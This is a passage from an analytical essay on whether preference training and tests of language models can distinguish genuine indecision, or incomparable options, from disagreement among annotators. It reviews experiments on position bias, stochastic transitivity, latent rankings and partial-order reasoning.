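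*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram and colleagues, also uses the record of which annotator made each choice. Its algorithm estimates from each annotator's choices how likely she is to belong to each of several types. It then trains one language model per type, weighting each annotator's choices by how likely she is to belong to that type, and repeats both steps.

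This can misclassify an undecided person as having a strong preference. Suppose the algorithm has two equally common types, one that picks law 90% of the time and one that picks philosophy 90% of the time. An undecided annotator answers ten such questions by coin flip and picks law six times. The odds that she is the law type are then 9⁶/9⁴, or 81 to 1, so the algorithm assigns her to that type with almost 99% probability. Ten coin flips split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so about three quarters of undecided annotators would be assigned to one type or the other with at least that probability. A third type that picks each option half the time would fix this example, but the developer has to allow for one.

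Chidambaram and colleagues argue for asking people to choose among three replies, and their argument has some bearing on gaps too. They consider a population in which half the people have certain tastes and half have exactly the opposite ones. Every pair of replies then splits evenly, so two-way choices can't reveal what those tastes are. People who flip a coin on every question produce the same even splits, but a third option can expose the difference. Suppose half the people want the shortest summary and half want the longest. If they choose among three lengths, nobody picks the medium one, whereas people who choose at random pick it a third of the time.

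But people who can't weigh brevity against detail may settle it by following one of the two at random, and then they will also pick the shortest or the longest summary and never the medium one. Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem recovers the distribution of tastes on the assumption that everyone has a complete reward function of a certain form. It therefore treats a person who switches between criteria as a mixture of people who each stick to one. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem, writing that in some cases "the very existence of a reward function may be questionable".

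### What authorship preserves

Isolated comparisons don't show which choices came from the same person, but ordinary text often does. A diary, a long letter or one person's forum posts may contain several related choices, and a language model learns to predict each one from the text before it. The following argument is about an ideal predictor, which real models may or may not approximate well.

Suppose each document in the training text has one author, who faces the choice between law and philosophy twice. Before the first choice, the predictor should give "law" a probability of 1/2 for either population. If the author picks law, she is certain to pick it again in the divided population but has only a 1/2 chance of doing so in the undecided one. This is another form of the repeated question from Saravanan and colleagues. If law counts as +1 and philosophy as −1, their formula for the average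 product of a person's two answers, μ² + τ, gives 1 for the divided population and 0 for the undecided one.

Next-token training rewards a model for learning to predict a person's second choice from their first. If each document records one person choosing twice between the same two options, the expected loss is one bit for each evenly split choice and zero for each certain one. In a divided population, where half the people always pick one option and half always pick the other, a model that ignores who wrote the document has a loss of two bits per document, while one that uses the first choice has a loss of only one. In an undecided population, where each person picks at random every time, no model can average less than two bits.

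In a mixed population, the predictor has to infer from an author's past choices whether that author is undecided or firm. Suppose 60% of authors are undecided and pick law or philosophy with equal probability, 20% always pick law, and 20% always pick philosophy. After an author picks law once, the chance of law next time is 70%. It rises to 79% after two law choices in a row and 96% after five, because undecided authors rarely produce long runs. A single switch from law to philosophy brings it back to 50%, since only undecided authors switch.

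So a model trained on the divided population's documents can look undecided or firm, depending on how a developer samples it. When the developer asks each question in a fresh conversation, the model shows the pattern of a gap. But if a document already contains a choice of philosophy over law, the model will choose philosophy over better-paid law every time, as a single decided person would. A model trained on the undecided population's documents would still choose evenly after the same earlier choice.

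Habit makes this evidence unreliable, just as it does with repeated questions. An anonymous forum thread also mixes several authors, and few people write about the same choice twice. But unlike a forced choice, text lets an author say that she went back and forth for months and finally tossed a coin. A model that imitates her text learns to produce such statements as well as the choice, much as if the data had included "cannot compare" as an answer. It is hard to guess how common these statements are, because people who write at length about a decision may not be typical of those who faced it.

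Standard preference training then discards this information. The reward model receives a request, a winning reply and a losing reply. The usual objective does not include which annotator made each choice, even if the developer knows.

A direct test would train two copies of one language model, one on choices by people with firm preferences who disagree with each other and the other on choices by undecided people, with the same overall frequencies. The copies should differ only by chance if the choices are shuffled and stripped of names, but they should differ in predicting a person's second choice if the choices are grouped by person. Saravanan and colleagues simulated populations with matched answer frequencies but did not train a language model on them. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text. With anonymous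 labels, the reward model agreed with the types' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the DPO model on 67.4%. All three types had complete preferences, so the experiment covers disagreement but not indecision.

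## Tests of trained language models

Shirali and colleagues simulated their annotators, so they knew which preferences lay behind every label. Nobody has that information for an ordinary chatbot, so researchers can only offer choices to the finished model and look for patterns in its answers. They usually require it to pick an option, which makes its answers ambiguous in much the same ways as people's.

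### Decisive answers and complete preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They instructed the models to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Larger models favoured the same outcome more consistently, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of emerging completeness (the ability to compare any two options). Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, with cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

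Decisiveness is only a rough proxy for completeness, because complete preferences can include any amount of indifference. A model that valued all 500 outcomes equally would have complete preferences but look indecisive. The proxy works better when a model is decisive, because a model that reliably picks one outcome doesn't act as if its preferences had a gap on that pair. Larger models therefore do seem to have less room for gaps. But training that pushes a model towards the more common answer would also make it decisive, even on questions that the people who supplied the data could not settle. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ.

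Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility model to the answers and took a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences. Their model gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and spread. Like distributional preference learning, such a model can closely match the graduates' choices, so a good fit does not rule out the pattern of a gap.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single token. The paper's "completeness" score is the probability that this token is one of the permitted labels, not a measure of whether the model can compare the portfolios.

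Eight of the twelve models scored above 0.99, which shows that they followed the instructions but not that they could compare the options. A model that chose at random between "A" and "B" would score 1. A low score wouldn't show that a model was unable to compare the options, either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens, which may include formatting symbols as well as any attempt to avoid the choice.

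### Position as a completion rule

Saravanan and colleagues assumed that undecided people flip a fair coin. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical portfolios to see how they choose when nothing favours either option. GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B put almost all their probability on one of the two labels. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with an average imbalance equivalent to about 58 to 42.

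Buchanan and Foster say this has no economic consequence, since the portfolios are the same. However, an appendix reports how often position decided the choice when the portfolios differed. For seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters are public), it gives the share of pairs on which a model picked the same position in both orders:

| Type of pair | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
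| One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| The higher return comes with a higher risk | 14% |
| Equally good according to the fitted utility function | 42% |

The order of the options never kept the models from choosing a clear improvement, but the models did use it to settle some trade-offs, as undecided people do when they always choose the option listed first.

When Buchanan and Foster had four models write out their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the option in the first position, other things being equal, rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

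### A car against $3,000

In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by always picking A.

This is close to a sweetening test, but the increases are far too large. More than tripling the money would settle the choice even for many people who couldn't compare the original options. A rise of $100 should be enough to make an indifferent chooser switch, but no test of that increase is reported.

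The example may even point towards a gap. If only one sum is worth exactly as much as the car, the researchers would have picked it only by coincidence. GPT-4o more likely answers by position over a range of sums around $3,000. Suppose the range runs from $2,500 to $4,000. The car can't be worth exactly as much to the model as both sums, because it would presumably choose $4,000 over $2,500 every time. It would then be choosing as if it had a gap. But a single illustrative example can't establish this, and a weak preference hidden by a strong position habit could produce the same range.

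Mazeika and colleagues also found that their utility models predicted unseen choices better when they averaged the language model's answers over both orders of the options. If the language model always picks the option labelled A, averaging turns its answers into an even split. An even split is consistent with both indifference and an inability to compare the options, so the improvement doesn't favour either explanation.

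Open-weight models make a more precise test possible, because a researcher can read off the probability of each answer. Let L(*x*, *y*) be the log odds of choosing *x* over *y*, corrected for position by comparing both orders. If the model's choices depend on one score per option, as in a Bradley–Terry model, then

L(A+, B) − L(A, B) = L(A+, A).

Improving A to A+ should therefore help it against B exactly as much as it helps it against the original A. With a gap, the improvement helps a lot against A but almost not at all against B. Six prompts are enough to check this, because there are three pairs and each is shown in two orders.

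The check would also have to rule out other explanations. A model may simply be good at recognizing that a higher return at the same risk is better, which would inflate the right side. Buchanan and Foster also found that the strength of a model's preference depends on the set-up, because adding a third portfolio worse than both others shifted the odds between the original two in every model.

Their own continuity test resembles a series of sweetenings. It compares one portfolio with several points on a path from a worse portfolio to a better one. All twelve models got a perfect score, but the score only records whether the odds of choosing one option over the other cross 50% somewhere along the path. It can't distinguish a model that switches at one point from a model that, over a long stretch of the path, chooses by the order in which the options are presented.

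### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that an inconsistent model may contain several consistent rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit (in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment), the larger of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording, presented the options in both orders and labelled them with random letters.

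They first tested whether one score per item could explain the answers. If a model chooses by comparing two scores after adding independent noise of the same kind to each, its choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The pooled snack choices broke this requirement in Si's reanalysis. GPT-OSS 20B also broke it. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but when the choice was between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman.

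Some violations will occur by chance in a finite sample. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. In nearly every case the real answers contained more violations than the simulated ones, and the excess remained when they kept the wording and the order fixed. (They justify the curve with an approximation for scores that lie close together, which may be a poor description of cities or isotopes.)

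Chawla and colleagues say that this rules out random utility models, by which they mean models whose scores have independent, identically distributed noise. Their own proposal is a random utility model in Block and Marschak's broader sense. The test doesn't rule out the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues either, because that model can break the rule when outcomes have unequal spreads.

A single undecided chooser can also break the rule. Suppose she always chooses better-paid law over law, but chooses law over philosophy 51% of the time at either salary. The rule requires her to choose better-paid law over philosophy 100% of the time. So we'd expect violations whether people can't compare the options or rank them differently.

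### What the number of rankings means

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings. For each choice, the mixture picks ranking *k* with a fixed probability, and the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is

α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) σ(θ*ᵢₖ* − θ*ⱼₖ*).

Here θ*ᵢₖ* is the score of item *i* in ranking *k*, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and α*ₖ* is the chance of choosing by a fair coin flip instead of the scores. They allowed up to five rankings and calculated an *effective number* of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight, 2 if two rankings share it equally, and 5 if all five do.

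| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
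| Human votes | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' checks on whether the calculation had settled.

This mixture fits the undecided graduate's choices with two equally weighted rankings, Nina's and Paul's, and no random choice. An effective number of 2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model contains two opinions.

Although α stands for a coin flip, it can't represent her indecision without adding randomness to her other choices, because it is the same for every pair within a ranking. If α were 0.5, better-paid law could beat law at most 75% of the time, but she chooses better-paid law every time. A gap that affects only some pairs will therefore tend to appear as extra rankings. A high α could come from gaps or ties spread over all the pairs, or from noise, and forced choices give no way to distinguish these causes.

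Chawla and colleagues introduced α because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. These responses might have helped to separate a gap from noise, but the procedure kept only the final label and discarded any answer without a valid one. They similarly dropped votes for "neither funnier" from the human joke ratings.

The largest numbers in the table, 4.89 and 4.86, are also among the least certain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and it failed when most choices were random. Both numbers are close to the maximum of five, so they could reflect more than five rankings, or answers with so little structure that the fit spreads its weight over all five available rankings.

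Prediction is a better test of whether the extra rankings are real. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, even though several of the fits for those topics used two or more rankings. The figure of 4.86 rankings for OLMo on cities therefore deserves little weight.

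In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used just one ranking even though the transitivity test had rejected a single score. OLMo's answers on half-lives, for example, had one of the largest excesses in the study but an effective number of 1.00. One ranking with added coin flips can't break the transitivity rule, so something other than rival rankings must cause those violations. A model might, for instance, compare different pairs by different features.

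### Whether the rankings come from people

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". In their view, several perspectives survive in the model because it learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values and then from annotators who also disagree. If they are right, pooling preserves the disagreement in a form that a researcher could separate into distinct perspectives, not only as even odds between options.

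The factual tasks are a useful check on this view because people don't have rival values about facts such as the population of Denver. Yet the effective number of rankings, averaged across the seven models, is 2.3 on the two factual tasks and 2.4 on the two tasks about morals and humour. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the effective number is 4.08 on half-lives, which is higher than on jokes.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual rankings to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, Denver is actually 19th, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Their explanation is sensible, but it means that the number of rankings can't be used to tell whether a model has inherited a conflict of values. Confusion might also explain some of the results on moral questions, where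 there is no official list to check the answers against.

The human votes in the Moral Machine data allow a more direct comparison with the models. The largest human ranking, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and has no counterpart to the second. Gemma 3 12B has two substantial rankings, but neither matches either human one.

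Only the majority's view survives in one of these models, while the other has rival rankings that don't resemble people's. Neither result fits the idea of an inherited parliament very well. Gemma 4's single ranking is closer to what training on the more common answer would produce. However, the study doesn't examine how training led to this, and the same model has 3.12 rankings of jokes.

The method also cannot show whether a ranking lasts from one choice to the next, a weakness of all pooled data. Each prompt contained one pair, and the fit used only the number of times each item beat each other item. A researcher could test for lasting rankings by asking for several choices in one conversation. If the model contains a few stable rankings, an early choice to protect the executive should predict later choices to protect the doctor. If it settles each hard case separately, the early choice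 should predict much less. Earlier answers might also influence later ones directly, so the researcher could compare the results with separate conversations that start with the same instructions but no earlier choices.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nothing independent confirms their rankings, and that noise shared between comparisons could look like several rankings. They suggest examining the models' written reasoning or internal activity. They describe only the models' behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

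### Training towards known preferences

Two of these studies also trained models towards preferences that the researchers had chosen, which avoids guessing what the original training data contained.

Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, a language model played six Americans with different ages, jobs and party loyalties, and each cast one vote for one of two outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its probability of choosing an outcome would match that outcome's share of the votes. If the six split three to three, the target probability was 50% for each outcome.

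This method deliberately trains the model to act undecided when three people vote firmly for each side, which is the first of the errors that pooling can cause. The researchers judged the model by comparing its answers with the majority vote, which can't show what it had learned about an even split.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a single utility function:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

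where μ is a portfolio's expected return, σ its standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. They aimed for β = 0.0001 in one copy of the model and 0.0045 in another. On portfolios outside the training set, the copies' choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training also penalised position effects, and both copies then split almost evenly between identical portfolios.

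The same method could train a gap into a model. Let A have a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and let B have 12% and 50%. The function with the higher β ranks A first, and the other ranks B first. Raising A's return to 6% doesn't change either ranking, but both functions rank the improved A above the original. A researcher could train a model to give even odds wherever the two functions disagree and to follow them wherever they agree. She could then run a sweetening test on this model, whose gap is known, to see whether position bias or the wording of the prompt hides the gap.

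### Reasoning about other people's gaps

A model may also have to deal with gaps in someone else's preferences, for example when it acts for a user. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* describes tests in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B answered questions about a list of someone's stated preferences. Some answers followed from the list by transitivity. For other questions, the list did not determine a preference between the two options, and the correct response was to say so.

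All four models were much less accurate when the correct response was that no answer followed, and in several settings they almost never gave that response. The gap in accuracy was smallest when an item was missing from the list and largest for comparisons, where the model had to work out that the list did not determine the answer.

The models made opposite mistakes on partial orders. Claude and Gemini tended to choose an item even when the pair was open. They used makeshift rules, such as counting how many other items each option beat, or rejected the list as incorrectly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call a pair open when a chain of preferences connected the two items. These two models scored well on open pairs and badly on settled ones, so a high score on open pairs alone doesn't show that a model can tell the two kinds apart.

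When the stated preferences didn't rank two bundles of items, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single most-preferred item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They rarely said that this was an assumption.

This is a failure of reasoning, and it is weak evidence about whether the models' own preferences have gaps. People can read a partial order correctly even if their own preferences are complete, and may misread one even if they can't choose between two careers themselves. The tests also treat every open pair as open for lack of information, although some could be incomparable in Pini and colleagues' sense.

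Still, the failure matters to a user who can't compare two options. A model that silently applies its own rule to fill that gap will give her a definite recommendation, much as if it had learned a ranking that she doesn't have. This can happen even if training preserved every gap in the data, because the model fills hers only when it reads her preferences.

A "cannot compare" answer in preference tests can also be hard to interpret. When the researchers offered "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer, Gemini became better at recognising pairs the list left open, but Claude also began to choose that answer for pairs the list settled. A model's choice of such an answer may therefore depend as much on the format as on whether it can rank the two things. Including pairs with an obvious answer, such as $4,000 against $2,500, would show how often a model chooses the "cannot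 compare" answer without reason.
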